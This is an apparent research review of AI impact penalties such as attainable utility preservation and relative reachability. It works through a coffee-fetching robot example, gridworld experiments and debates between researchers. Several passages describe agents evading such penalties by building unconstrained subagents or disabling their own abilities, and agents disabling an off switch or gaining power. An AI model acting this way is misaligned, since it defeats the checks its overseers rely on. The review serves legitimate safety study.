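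Suppose the coffee robot has three other goals: beans for tomorrow, four dollars for the bus, and a clean kitchen. If the robot does nothing, it can attain each goal at a value of 1. The owner has exactly four dollars, so if the robot buys coffee, it can no longer attain the bus fare goal. Making coffee lowers the attainable value of a clean kitchen by 0.1, because the robot would need a step to wash the pot. The table gives the change in each attainable value.

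| | Beans for tomorrow | Four dollars for the bus | Clean kitchen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee with the last beans | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Make coffee from a full tin | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Buy coffee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

If making coffee would use the last beans, buying scores $10 - 0.33\beta$ and making scores $10 - 0.37\beta$, so the robot goes to the café. If the tin is full, making scores $10 - 0.03\beta$ and the robot stays in the kitchen. This improves on counting features, which sends the robot to the café however many beans there are. Under AUP, there is also a reason to leave the café's beans out of the penalty, because the café has sacks of them and using a few doesn't put any of the robot's three goals out of reach.

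The measure penalizes using scarce things, but only if one of the goals needs them. If we add a fourth goal, to have four dollars for lunch, then with the last beans, buying coffee has a mean of 0.5 and making it has a mean of 0.28. The robot now makes the coffee, although the supplies in the house and the owner's money are the same as before. If we instead replace the first goal with having exactly 20 scoops in the tin, and the tin starts with 20, using one scoop is penalized as much as using the last beans was before. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, under certain conditions, AUP with one such goal for every state is a version of relative reachability.

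Turner expected the choice of goals to matter less for more capable agents. For a robot on a factory floor, he proposed goals moderately related to its surroundings, such as cleaning and stacking pallets. For an advanced agent, he thought a random set might do, because power helps with almost any goal, so a large gain in power would show up whichever goals the designers picked. This argument is plausible for an agent taking over a power station, but it doesn't help with the coffee, because neither beans nor bus fare gives the robot much power.

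The penalty measures changes in the robot's own abilities, not its owner's. Turner considered measuring what people could attain, but found this complicated and used the agent's abilities as a stand-in. The two can differ in small ways. If the robot puts the owner's reading glasses in a drawer, its penalty is tiny because it can still bring them to her at any time, but she may spend the afternoon looking for them.

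### Why serving the coffee is nearly free

In the original example, the coffee on the desk counted as a changed feature and incurred a penalty of $\beta$. The penalty is much smaller under AUP, because the robot was already able to serve coffee before it did so.

Suppose the designers add "coffee served" to the list of goals, and the robot is three steps away from serving it. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the attainable value of this goal is $0.9^3 = 0.73$ if the robot waits for a step and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ if it acts. The step changes the value by 0.08, which adds 0.02 to the mean when there are four goals on the list. Later consequences are also penalized less. The owner's finished letter added another $\beta$ when it counted as a separate change. Under this penalty, only the change in the robot's ability to help her finish the letter counts, and that change is small because the robot could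 already help by bringing her coffee.

Small penalties can add up, though. With the stepwise baseline, the value of "coffee served" rises from 0.73 to 1 over the three steps, a total change of 0.27. For a result 50 steps away, the value starts at about 0.005, so the total change is almost 1. The coffee's penalty is small because it is quick to fetch, and a long project such as a cancer cure would incur a much larger one. A discount closer to 1 reduces the penalty. At 0.99 per step, the total for the coffee falls to 0.03.

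These charges are all for *gains* in ability. If the measure counts only losses, serving the coffee costs nothing at all.

### Counting losses or counting all differences

Relative reachability normally counts only losses, using $\max(d, 0)$ for a difference $d$, while AUP counts gains as well, using $|d|$. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a separate choice for designers, and either measure would work with either function.

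Counting only losses seems natural for a household robot. If the robot mends a broken coffee machine, it can do something it couldn't do before, and a measure that counts all differences penalizes the repair as much as breaking the machine. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalties on differences can get in the way of desirable change more than penalties on decreases do.

Turner's reason for counting gains is that they can be dangerous. In his account, an agent that departs from doing nothing either uses up resources that other goals would need or puts itself in a better position for many goals at once. A coffee robot that acquires its owner's bank card and car keys has lost no ability, so a losses-only measure gives it no penalty. Turner expected AUP to discourage this, and to discourage an agent from making general improvements to itself. It would make only the small improvements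 that its task needed. (The choice also affects whether an agent disables its off switch.)

The two kinds of gain are hard to separate by size. A cancer cure lets an AI bring about a great many things, and so does control of a hospital. If the measure heavily penalizes gaining control of the hospital, it may also heavily penalize finding the cure.

### Turner's theorem

Turner proved a theorem that he called "no free attainable utility". Let $Q_u(a)$ be how well the agent could achieve goal $u$ after taking action $a$, let $u_A$ be the agent's own goal, and let $\varnothing$ be doing nothing. If

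$$Q_{u_A}(a) \neq Q_{u_A}(\varnothing),$$

then there is another goal $u$ for which $Q_u(a) \neq Q_u(\varnothing)$. An agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal.

His proof in *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers an action that improves the agent's prospects. Such an action raises the probability of an observation that scores highly for the agent's goal. That observation also scores highly for other goals, so the agent's prospects for those goals improve too. A shorter argument is that halving every score in the agent's own goal produces a different goal, whose attainable value changes whenever the original's does.

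The shorter argument shows that the theorem establishes little about the penalty's size. The theorem guarantees a penalty above zero only if the set of measured goals includes every goal a computer could calculate, and even then the affected goal may be a near copy of the agent's own. If a designer chooses three goals instead, the penalty could be zero. Turner accepted this limit when a commenter raised it, but thought the result would hold in practice for many smaller sets, again because of power.

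He took the theorem as evidence that no clever plan can advance the agent's goal while leaving all its other abilities unchanged. The same commenter took it to mean that the penalty pushes the agent towards doing nothing. Both readings are fair, because a penalty that no plan can avoid also applies to a harmless plan to fetch coffee.

### Measuring the agent's own goal

Turner had suggested in 2018 that designers might need to measure only the agent's ability to pursue its own goal, and in 2020 he worked this out in detail. An agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals is only a proxy for its power, and a clever agent could gain power without changing the proxy. It might build a machine that detects when the agent is pursuing one of the measured goals and holds it back. If the only measured goal is the agent's own, the machine would hinder the agent in pursuing that goal.

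A direct substitution would penalise the agent for the reward it earns by finishing its task, so Turner removed that reward from the comparison. He also removed the penalty on losses. With $R$ as the task reward, the penalty became

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\, 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s, \varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is how much more reward is still to come if the agent acts ($s_a$) than if it waits ($s_\varnothing$). The denominator is what the agent loses by waiting one step, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

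Delivering the coffee incurs no penalty under this formula, because a robot that has collected its 10 points has less reward still to come. At each earlier step on the quickest route to the desk, the gain from acting almost equals the loss from waiting, so their ratio is about 1 and the penalty is about $\lambda$. The penalty per step is about the same whether the quickest route is a walk to the kitchen or something far more drastic.

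The beans, the money and the pot no longer matter, unless using them changes how soon the robot can collect its reward. The vase no longer matters either. Krakovna objected that this version can't prevent side effects even in principle. Her example was an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. The AI incurs no penalty for the pandemic, because the pandemic doesn't make it better at designing viruses, but it does incur one for reading biology textbooks. Turner agreed that his equations would do badly on ordinary side effects. He had designed them for superintelligent systems, where he thought the main danger was an agent seeking power.

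Another critic, Rohin Shah, doubted that the underlying idea made sense, and asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner's analogy was a factory manager told to make plenty of paperclips this month without expanding capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines or make people work longer hours. Turner thought these were good questions but still believed the idea had some merit.

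### Building a second agent

All these measures concern what the agent itself can do, so an agent might avoid the penalty by getting something else to act. Turner claimed that AUP gives an agent no incentive to shift its impact onto others, but Stuart Armstrong disputed this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

In his gridworld, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could get a red button pressed. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the first robot is penalized for walking down it because it could then get the red button pressed sooner. If the penalty weight is high, the robot takes a long detour instead.

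But the robot can build a second robot, or *subagent*, from parts nearby. The subagent walks down the short corridor while the first robot stays at home. The first robot is no closer to the red button than before, so it incurs no penalty. This works only if the first robot gives up control of the subagent. If it could order the subagent to press the red button, pressing the button would count as one of the first robot's own abilities.

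How much the trick achieves depends on the baseline. With the inaction baseline, the subagent still can't press the red button without a penalty, but it can gain the *power* to press it. The stepwise baseline, as AUP uses it, is even weaker. The robot programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then act without restrictions. During those turns, the robot could reach the red button as quickly as before, so building the subagent incurs no penalty. From then on the robot does nothing, so its penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

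The trick doesn't work against a penalty on losses. If the robot gives its own legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and loses points, unless the subagent still obeys the robot. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine AUP much more than they do relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit an agent's power and relative reachability to preserve its options. The objection therefore weakens the main reason for counting gains without removing the drawbacks.

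Even without a subagent, the robot could disable its own ability to turn corners and then walk down the short corridor, because a robot that can't turn can't get to the red button. Armstrong argues more generally that a penalty based on an agent's future options gives the agent a reason to restrict those options in convenient ways.

Armstrong's examples are toy worlds, and a real subagent would have to satisfy many more constraints at once if the measure included many goals. Building one would also take resources. He replied that a capable agent would have many more actions to choose from and would only need to reduce its penalty, not eliminate it. Naiff and Goel also judge the restrictions on a subagent too loose to stop the agent from gaining power.

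One commenter proposed deleting the comparison with doing nothing, but saw that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the measured goals. The commenter attributed the loophole to the formula not distinguishing people from subagents, and compared the problem to assigning responsibility within a family. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is to blame depends on factors such as Carl's age, which a simple formula leaves out. Turner called responsibility a red herring and expected a simple measure to be enough.

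Turner had hoped that measuring the agent's own goal would remove the incentive to build a subagent. A commenter called Ofer first pointed out a way round that too, and Armstrong spelled it out. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished on time, but not if it is finished a turn late. The agent is then equally well placed to collect its reward whether it works on the subagent or pauses for a turn, so the work incurs no penalty. Turner largely accepted the point and wondered whether some other design would avoid it. He didn't think the objection was fatal, because earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be fixable, but this one had survived his other repairs, which he took as some evidence that it was harder.

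## Whether wanted and unwanted effects can be told apart without human values

Every answer to the coffee-fetching problem requires the designer to choose a penalty weight, the effects to exempt, the changes the agent may undo, or the other goals to measure. Supporters and critics of impact penalties disagree about whether she can make such choices without building human values into the measure.

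### Why a value-free measure would be useful

*low impact* calls the question of which changes matter to people "complicated, fragile, high in algorithmic complexity". A full answer would be very long, and small mistakes could do a lot of damage. The hope is that the *amount* of change is simpler. The page describes two ways this could work out. Researchers might find a formal definition that survives a few years of attempts to break it. Or they might train an AI to make low-impact plans without being able to define low impact themselves, which the page describes as much more nerve-racking.

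In his early work on the subject, Turner gave a strategic reason for defining an impact penalty without human values. Designers need the penalty mainly in case their attempt to teach an AI those values fails. If the penalty depends on the same teaching, one mistake can ruin both. For example, an AI that has wrongly learned that its owner doesn't care about her vases would get no penalty for breaking them. Turner also argued that if designers could reliably measure which changes were good and which were bad, they wouldn't need the penalty, because they could tell the AI to bring about the good ones.

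In an AXRP interview, Filan asked Krakovna what separates a butterfly that changes next year's weather from somebody who deliberately makes a hurricane hit a city, apart from people caring about one and not the other. Krakovna replied that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and *value-agnostic*, meaning independent of what people want. She credited this point to Rohin Shah.

She didn't think it was a serious loss, because designers can put some human preferences into the measure. She was less certain that doing so would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general. One possible advantage was that a reward with a separate part for low impact might be easier for people to interpret.

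### Good effects that nobody asked for

Side effects are easy to define without mentioning values. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) defines them by how the real world changes, and the definition covers both good and bad changes. But a penalty based on such a definition discourages good changes too.

Lindner and colleagues imagine that the system running their chemical plant discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work. The system should capture it, but an impact penalty discourages it from doing so. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* lists the same fault in the future-task method, which doesn't distinguish good high impact from bad.

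A designer might accept this loss for the sake of safety, especially since Lindner and colleagues concede that very good surprises may be unlikely. The loss is greater when the good effects are the reason for the task, as with the letter that the owner finishes after her coffee.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) weights all its goals equally. A designer could give more weight to the goals people care about, but Lindner and colleagues say that specifying those values is still an open problem.

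### The bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) uses a thought experiment to argue that no measure can avoid the problem. A robot's fastest route to its destination is through a shallow pool, and on the way it would kick a bucket of water from the edge into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. Armstrong asks whether kicking the bucket is reversible.

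In Armstrong's first example, the bucket holds ordinary water. People care only about having roughly that much, so the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. In the second, somebody has carefully balanced the water for an industrial process. People care about the exact balance of salts, which takes a lot of difficult work to restore. In the third, the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died. She cares about the exact molecules, which nobody can ever restore.

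Adjusting the penalty weight doesn't help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has three other goals: to recover the same amount of water, the same salt mixture and the same molecules. Kicking any of the three buckets lowers its ability to achieve these goals by 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, so the mean change is 0.5. The shortcut is worth 0.3 points. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 0.5, and the robot walks round all three buckets. At $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.25, and it kicks all three. No value of $\beta$ makes it kick the ordinary bucket but walk round the bathwater.

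If the designer puts all the weight on the goal each bucket's owner cares about, the penalties at $\beta = 1$ are 0 for the ordinary water, 0.5 for the industrial water and 1 for the bathwater. The robot then kicks only the ordinary bucket. But to set those weights, the designer had to know what each owner wanted.

Avoiding every bucket would not solve the problem either. Armstrong points out that almost every action is irreversible with respect to some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

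Krakovna replied that designers can include this information in two ways. They can lower the weight of the whole penalty when the task is more important, for instance if the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire. They can also put weights on the states or goals that the penalty covers. She added that a robot could infer people's preferences from the state in which it finds the world, without asking them. In her view, a measure would still be worthwhile if it needed less information about preferences than learning human values in general does.

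Armstrong agreed that low impact requires some human preferences, but he thought it does not require all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. This partly answers Turner's worry about relying on value learning twice, since a system might learn the shared preferences correctly even if it got the rest wrong.

### Attempts to do without preferences

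Turner thought the bucket was the wrong test. AUP is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, and he said that it doesn't need a definition of having little effect on somebody. He saw no real risk in leaving the bucket alone. Krakovna answered that Armstrong's objection still applied, because a measure without information about preferences would penalize kicking a valuable bucket as much as kicking a worthless one. Turner agreed that this summarized the objection well but said that he and Armstrong had a deeper disagreement about what needed to be done.

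Another commenter, michaelcohen, suggested that AUP might get the cases right by itself, though he was very unsure. He reasoned that most goals don't depend on particular molecules, so the robot's ability to pursue them falls by roughly what it would cost to recreate the bucket's contents. An expensive salt mixture would therefore get a larger penalty than a cheap one, without any information about human preferences. If AUP did work this way, it would protect the industrial water but not the bathwater, which is precious to one person but useless for almost every purpose.

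Donald Hobson proposed judging a change by its later effects. If someone is about to tip the bucket into the pool, changing the water in it makes no difference worth tracking. But if someone is about to pour it into a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the salts are exactly right, the change matters a great deal. One of his rules was that a robot shouldn't knowingly affect large amounts of energy. It could shuffle cards or stir the air, but it couldn't twitch its elbow in just the way that would cause a hurricane.

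This handles the butterfly and the hurricane well, because it separates them by how predictable the effect is and how much energy is involved. It would also separate the ordinary bucket from the industrial one if the industrial process would fail visibly. Hobson called it a rough sketch and said he wouldn't be surprised if nothing along those lines worked. Armstrong objected that physical similarity doesn't match what people accept as similar. Someone who just needs a liquid may be happy with purple-tinted alcohol, but the widow would accept no substitute for the bathwater.

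The widow's grief is also an effect of kicking the bucket, so a measure that covered enough of the future could count it. But her grief involves very little energy, and so do the gasps of people who find that their cars are pink. The measure would have to penalize her grief heavily and the gasps lightly, and it is hard to see how to set those penalties without using human values.

### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

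Shah described the difficulty as a conflict between three properties that an impact measure should have. It should be objective, meaning it doesn't depend on human values; safe, meaning it prevents catastrophes; and useful, meaning the AI can still get things done. He thought it was hard to have all three. Impact measures were clearly designed for the first two, he said, but their designers usually had little to say about the third.

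Designers of the coffee robot can get two of the three properties, objectivity, safety and usefulness, by giving up the third. A heavy penalty on every changed feature is objective and safe, but the owner gets no coffee. A light penalty is also objective and gets her the coffee, but it may no longer deter serious damage. If she tells the robot which changes she minds, it can be both safe and useful, but the measure then depends on her preferences.

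Shah expected the three properties to be incompatible but did not prove it. His condition for safety concerns only catastrophes. Losing the bathwater would be terrible for the widow, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe in his sense, so a measure could fail with all three buckets and still be safe. This leaves some room for Turner's position. If seizing power looks the same whatever people want, a value-free measure might prevent it even though it couldn't tell the buckets apart.

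There is less room to do without human values than it seems, because the AI still has to be useful. An AI that is safe only in a narrow sense may do a great deal of ordinary damage, and people might use it only for tasks important enough to justify that damage. The AI also has to distinguish large gains in power from large benefits, such as a cancer cure.

### Learning the distinction or writing it down

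If telling wanted effects from unwanted ones requires human values, an AI could learn which changes people object to. In the comments under *low impact*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this made a separate impact measure unnecessary. He reasoned that an AI that can learn the concept of a big change can use it to predict which changes people will call important. If 1% of big changes are important, the AI can predict at least as well as if it gave every big change a 1% chance of being important. He also thought low impact was unlikely to have a clean theoretical definition, and that learning had a better record than working things out by hand.

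Yudkowsky replied that people can make only a limited number of checks. He imagined ten people who can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones in a day, or 440 in total. If the AI ranks a catastrophic action as the 1,000th most worrying item on its list, nobody will look at it. He also feared that a learned concept would work in training but fail in some strange case when the AI gained new options, much as certain patterns of static can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. If people understood the core of low impact, they could be more confident about what the AI had learned.

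Christiano's argument is convincing for predictions in familiar situations, but Yudkowsky worries about unfamiliar ones. An experiment with inferred preferences produced a small example of each.

### Reading preferences from the state of a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds on the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In its example, Alice has been using a room with a fragile vase in the middle, and the vase is still intact. A robot that arrives later can infer that she has been walking round the vase and therefore cares about it.

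Their method works backwards from the state $s_0$ in which the robot finds the room. Let $\theta$ be a set of numbers for how much Alice values each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. For each possible $\theta$, the method calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room as it is:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \theta),$$

where $\tau$ runs over all the sequences of states and actions that end in $s_0$. It then searches for the $\theta$ that makes $s_0$ most likely and adds the resulting reward to the one the designer specified.

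Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless Alice would break the vase on half of her trips across the room and a careful Alice on one in twenty. An unbroken vase is then 1.9 times as likely after one trip if she is careful, and about 600 times as likely after ten. The carpets provide much less evidence, because they look the same whether or not she likes walking on them.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability and with a simple penalty on changed features. The most relevant test for the coffee-fetching problem involves a toy train that stops after ten steps without a fresh battery. Nobody restocks the batteries once they are used. Alice wants the train to keep running, but in the harder version the robot gets its task reward only for standing at a purple door.

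Both penalties treated using a battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. The robot with inferred preferences saw that the train was running and that one of the two original batteries was gone. It concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, so it delivered the remaining battery. A coffee robot that found a half-empty tin of beans and a bin full of used filters could similarly conclude that people wanted the beans to be used.

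The method also inferred that Alice didn't want batteries, because that preference is almost impossible to distinguish from wanting the train to run. The mistake did no harm here, but a similar one might in the owner's kitchen, if the robot decided from the half-empty tin that she wanted to get rid of her beans.

In another test, the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken but directly in the robot's way. An unbroken vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot with inferred preferences broke it. Both penalties protected it. (This happened only when the robot knew where Alice had started. If it didn't, it also considered routes on which she would have come across the vase.)

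The two tests suggest that inferred preferences and a general penalty fail in different situations. The penalty blocked a change that Alice wanted, and the inference missed a change that she had never had occasion to avoid. In both tests, though, the robot's description of the room already reflected human values, because the designers wrote the list of features by hand and chose to include broken vases. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot full knowledge of how the room worked. They acknowledge that this and the hand-written features are unrealistic assumptions.

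*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that agents that learn alongside simulated people come to represent those people's preferences without being taught to. Designers could train an agent on an imperfect reward and then extract a better one from what it has learned.

### A learned penalty for harm alone

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) keeps a separate penalty but has the agent learn it after deployment, from human feedback or its own exploration. The agent puts its task first, then reduces negative side effects as far as it can without losing more task performance than a set allowance, called the *slack*.

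Suppose the coffee robot's fastest plan takes 10 minutes and its slack is 5 minutes. It considers every plan that takes up to 15 minutes and chooses the one with the smallest learned penalty. If the owner has never objected to coffee on her desk or to used filters in the bin, neither adds to the penalty. The penalty also can't make the robot do nothing, because doing nothing isn't among the plans it considers. But if all of those plans are harmful, it will still carry out one of them.

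Almost no part of this penalty is free of human values, since people's judgments can determine what counts as harm. Those judgments also depend on how the agent collects them. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that different kinds of feedback introduced different biases, which affected what the agent identified as a negative side effect. For example, an owner who comments only on what she sees might never mention the beans.

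In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the agent chooses what kind of feedback to ask for in different situations. This helped it reduce both avoidable and unavoidable side effects in four simulated settings. Choosing questions well can reduce how much information people have to provide, but the information still comes from them.

### A goal that the agent learns later

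*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a situation in which avoiding side effects follows from not yet knowing the goal. The designer knows the true reward, but the agent has only a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over possible rewards until the designer tells it the true one at some time $t$. Before then, the agent can't learn anything more about the goal, and afterwards it pursues the goal as well as it can.

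Their main theorem says that the expected value of what the agent does is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\right].$$

$\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible rewards, $\gamma$ is the discount per step, and $\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the agent's average ability to pursue a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The best agent therefore balances earning reward while it waits against keeping its ability to pursue whatever goal it may learn about.

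This improves on a penalty for all change, because the coffee on the desk incurs no penalty unless it interferes with a later goal. But the result depends on $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose kicking the bucket earns 1 point now and loses 20 points later if the true goal turns out to require that particular water. Ignoring the discount, the robot should kick the bucket if the probability of such a goal is below 5%. Setting that probability well requires knowing how likely people are to care about the water. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that $\mathcal{D}$ is hard to specify. They think existing methods produce behaviour that is reasonably insensitive to it, and call for more theory on this point.

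They tested that idea by comparing an AUP agent with an ordinary one in two gridworlds. In one, the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in the other it could bump into a person. After ten steps, they scored each agent on how well it could still pursue a goal it had not known about. The AUP agent scored higher on 78% of 1,000 random goals in the crate world, but on only 49% in the world with the person. They were unsure why the results differed.

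The AUP agent beat the ordinary agent on the goal its designers had in mind, by 472 and 495 points in the two test worlds. This is unsurprising, since they built AUP to pass these tests. On the exact opposite goal, it scored only 2 and 20 points lower than the ordinary agent. These opposite-goal scores are probably the best evidence here for a benefit that doesn't depend on human values, because the agent kept most of its ability to help whichever goal was right. But both worlds were tiny, and in the second one the advantage on random goals almost vanished.

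The theorem also treats greater ability as an advantage, whereas AUP penalises large gains in ability. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent seeking power might stop people from correcting it. Their model rules this out by assuming that people reveal the true goal whatever the agent does, but a coffee robot with a front-door key might be harder to correct.

### Counting what happens to other people

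*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds other people to an AUP-style measure without learning what they want. The paper's gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal square.

The side-effect penalty counts losses in the agent's own ability to pursue random goals. A separate empathy term uses the same goals to estimate how the agent's actions affect the other person's prospects, and counts both gains and losses. The agent can get trapped in a vat itself, so it learns from experience that being trapped is bad for nearly any goal.

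In the basic version with a person trapped in a vat, the agent with only the penalty rescued them in 0.3% of episodes, because the penalty made it preserve the vat. With the empathy term added, it rescued them in 99.8%. When nobody was trapped, the agent using the full method left 99.2% of the vats intact.

This large improvement uses no information about what the person wants, but designers still decided that other people's prospects count and how much to weigh them against a broken vat. The method also works because being trapped is bad for almost any goal. A term based on random goals would probably miss the loss of a bucket of bathwater, which is bad for very few of them.

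Tong and colleagues suggest using large language models in future work. A model that understands instructions could plausibly tell the robot that people keep coffee beans in order to use them, and that a widow might treasure an ordinary-looking bucket of water. It would have learned this from human writing, so the distinction would still come from human values, but the designer wouldn't have to supply it. An agent given this information might still not act on it. The office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* sometimes made unauthorised changes even when their instructions were clear.

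### What would settle the dispute

The bucket example is evidence against the most ambitious version of the hope that wanted and unwanted effects can be told apart without human values. A measure that includes only the robot, the bucket and the pool must give all three cases the same penalty. Avoiding this would require a rule that accounts for later effects and gives the widow's grief more weight than people's surprise at pink cars, without using human preferences.

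A weaker hope is that a general penalty reduces how much an AI needs to know about people. An experiment could test this by giving two agents the same 100 human judgments. One would use them to learn a complete reward, and the other only to set the weights in a fixed impact measure. Researchers would then put both agents in unfamiliar houses, make them better at planning, and count the harms they caused and the wanted changes they failed to make. If the agent with the fixed measure did better, the value-free part of the measure would be helping. If it needed just as many judgments to do equally well, designers might as well teach the values directly.

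The same experiment could test Turner's worry about shared mistakes by adding the penalty to the learned reward and checking whether the two fail in the same cases. If each missed one harm in ten and their mistakes were independent, only one in a hundred would get past both. If their mistakes were the same, the penalty would catch nothing the reward had missed. Researchers could also run this check on a language model, using one model to judge the task and a separate penalty for side effects.

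## Whether penalised agents still complete their tasks

Shah complained that designers of impact measures said little about usefulness. But several of them ran experiments, which give some idea of how much of a task an agent still completes under a penalty.

Many of the results provide little evidence about the coffee-fetching problem, which arises only when the task itself requires a change that the penalty covers. An agent that only has to walk to a square can finish with its surroundings unchanged, so there is no intended effect to penalise. The problem is most serious when the required change is large or the agent can't reverse it.

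### Boxes, belts and coins

In the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tested each of three baselines (the starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with each of three deviation measures in small gridworlds. The measures were relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, a simpler measure based on how hard it is to return to the baseline. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. The scores are averages over 20 runs, scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour.

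| World | Reward | Change the task requires | Score with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | 50 for reaching a square | None | 0.8 |
| Vase belt | 50 for taking the vase off the belt | Moving the vase, which is reversible | 0.98 |
| Box | 50 for reaching a square, −1 per move | Pushing a box, which is irreversible | 0 |

Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline. With the starting-state baseline, both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, which scored 0. With the inaction baseline, the discounted version of relative reachability also scored 0 on the vase belt, because the agent put the vase back after collecting its reward. Unreachability scored 0 in the box world with every baseline.

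Only the box world requires an irreversible change. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. After pushing it right, the agent could push it back, but would then be standing on the other side of the box, so neither option lets it restore the starting state. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, the agent still completed the task, and it pushed the box to the right, which is the less permanent change.

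This is some evidence against the objection, but the box is an obstacle on the way to the goal, so moving it is like using up the beans. Nothing in that world corresponds to the coffee on the desk. Krakovna and colleagues also report each penalty's score at the best of eight weights, so a high score shows only that at least one weight worked.

The 2020 future-task paper by Krakovna and colleagues has a better test case, based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent earns 1 point for each coin it collects, and a collected coin disappears. The agent can then no longer reach any state that contains that coin, so the task itself requires an irreversible change. Boxes block the way, and the fastest routes leave them stuck against walls, which counts as a side effect.

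With two coins and two boxes, an agent without a penalty caused 2 side effects per episode. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the start also caused 2, because it lost that reward as soon as it took a coin. The agent with the exact future-task reward caused none. With three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the same reward caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for the agent without a penalty.

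These agents completed the task partly because of how Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight. They tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the neural network. The results therefore can't show how often a penalty stops an agent from finishing. In the two-coin world, however, a single weight let the agent finish an irreversible task and prevented all the side effects.

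In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) report that a penalty based on the distance between states prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while still letting agents complete their tasks. They prove that the size of this penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, so a robot isn't penalised for instrumental effects that it reverses, such as opening a door and closing it again. But the coffee is still on the desk at the end, so delivering it would be penalised unless the distance measure ignored it.

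### The off switch

In the same 2019 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in a world where the agent should leave its task unfinished. The episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it first disables an off switch.

With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties applied only to losses, but left it alone when they applied to all differences. This is likely because an agent that stays on can do more than one that is switched off, and a penalty on losses doesn't apply to that gain. With the starting-state baseline, every penalty kept the agent from disabling the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible.

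Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that counting all differences hinders desirable change more. The off-switch world can't measure this drawback, because disabling the switch is the only way to finish the task, so an agent that never moved would pass the test. The result also didn't hold in a similar gridworld where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

### SafeLife

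Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) is a larger test built from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in marked squares, or 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit. Existing green patterns don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far those patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

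Their trial penalty deducted a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting state, except cells containing the agent or its goals. In the coffee example, this would penalise changes to the beans but not the coffee on the desk. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels. In the creation task, the agent adds cells, either on a still board or on one with *spawners*, which keep producing new cells at random.

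| Penalty per cell | Task done, still board | Damage, still board | Task done, spawners | Damage, spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.35 | 48% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.33 | 39% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.21 | 29% | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 0.13 | 3% | 0.07 |

On the still board, a penalty of 1 cut the damage by 40% and the completed work by about an eighth, which seems a reasonable trade. With spawners, the same penalty cut the damage by only 15% and the work by 40%. The results were similar for the removal task. On a still board, the agent did 76% of the task without a penalty and 70% at a penalty of 1, but with spawners it did 1% at a penalty of 1.5.

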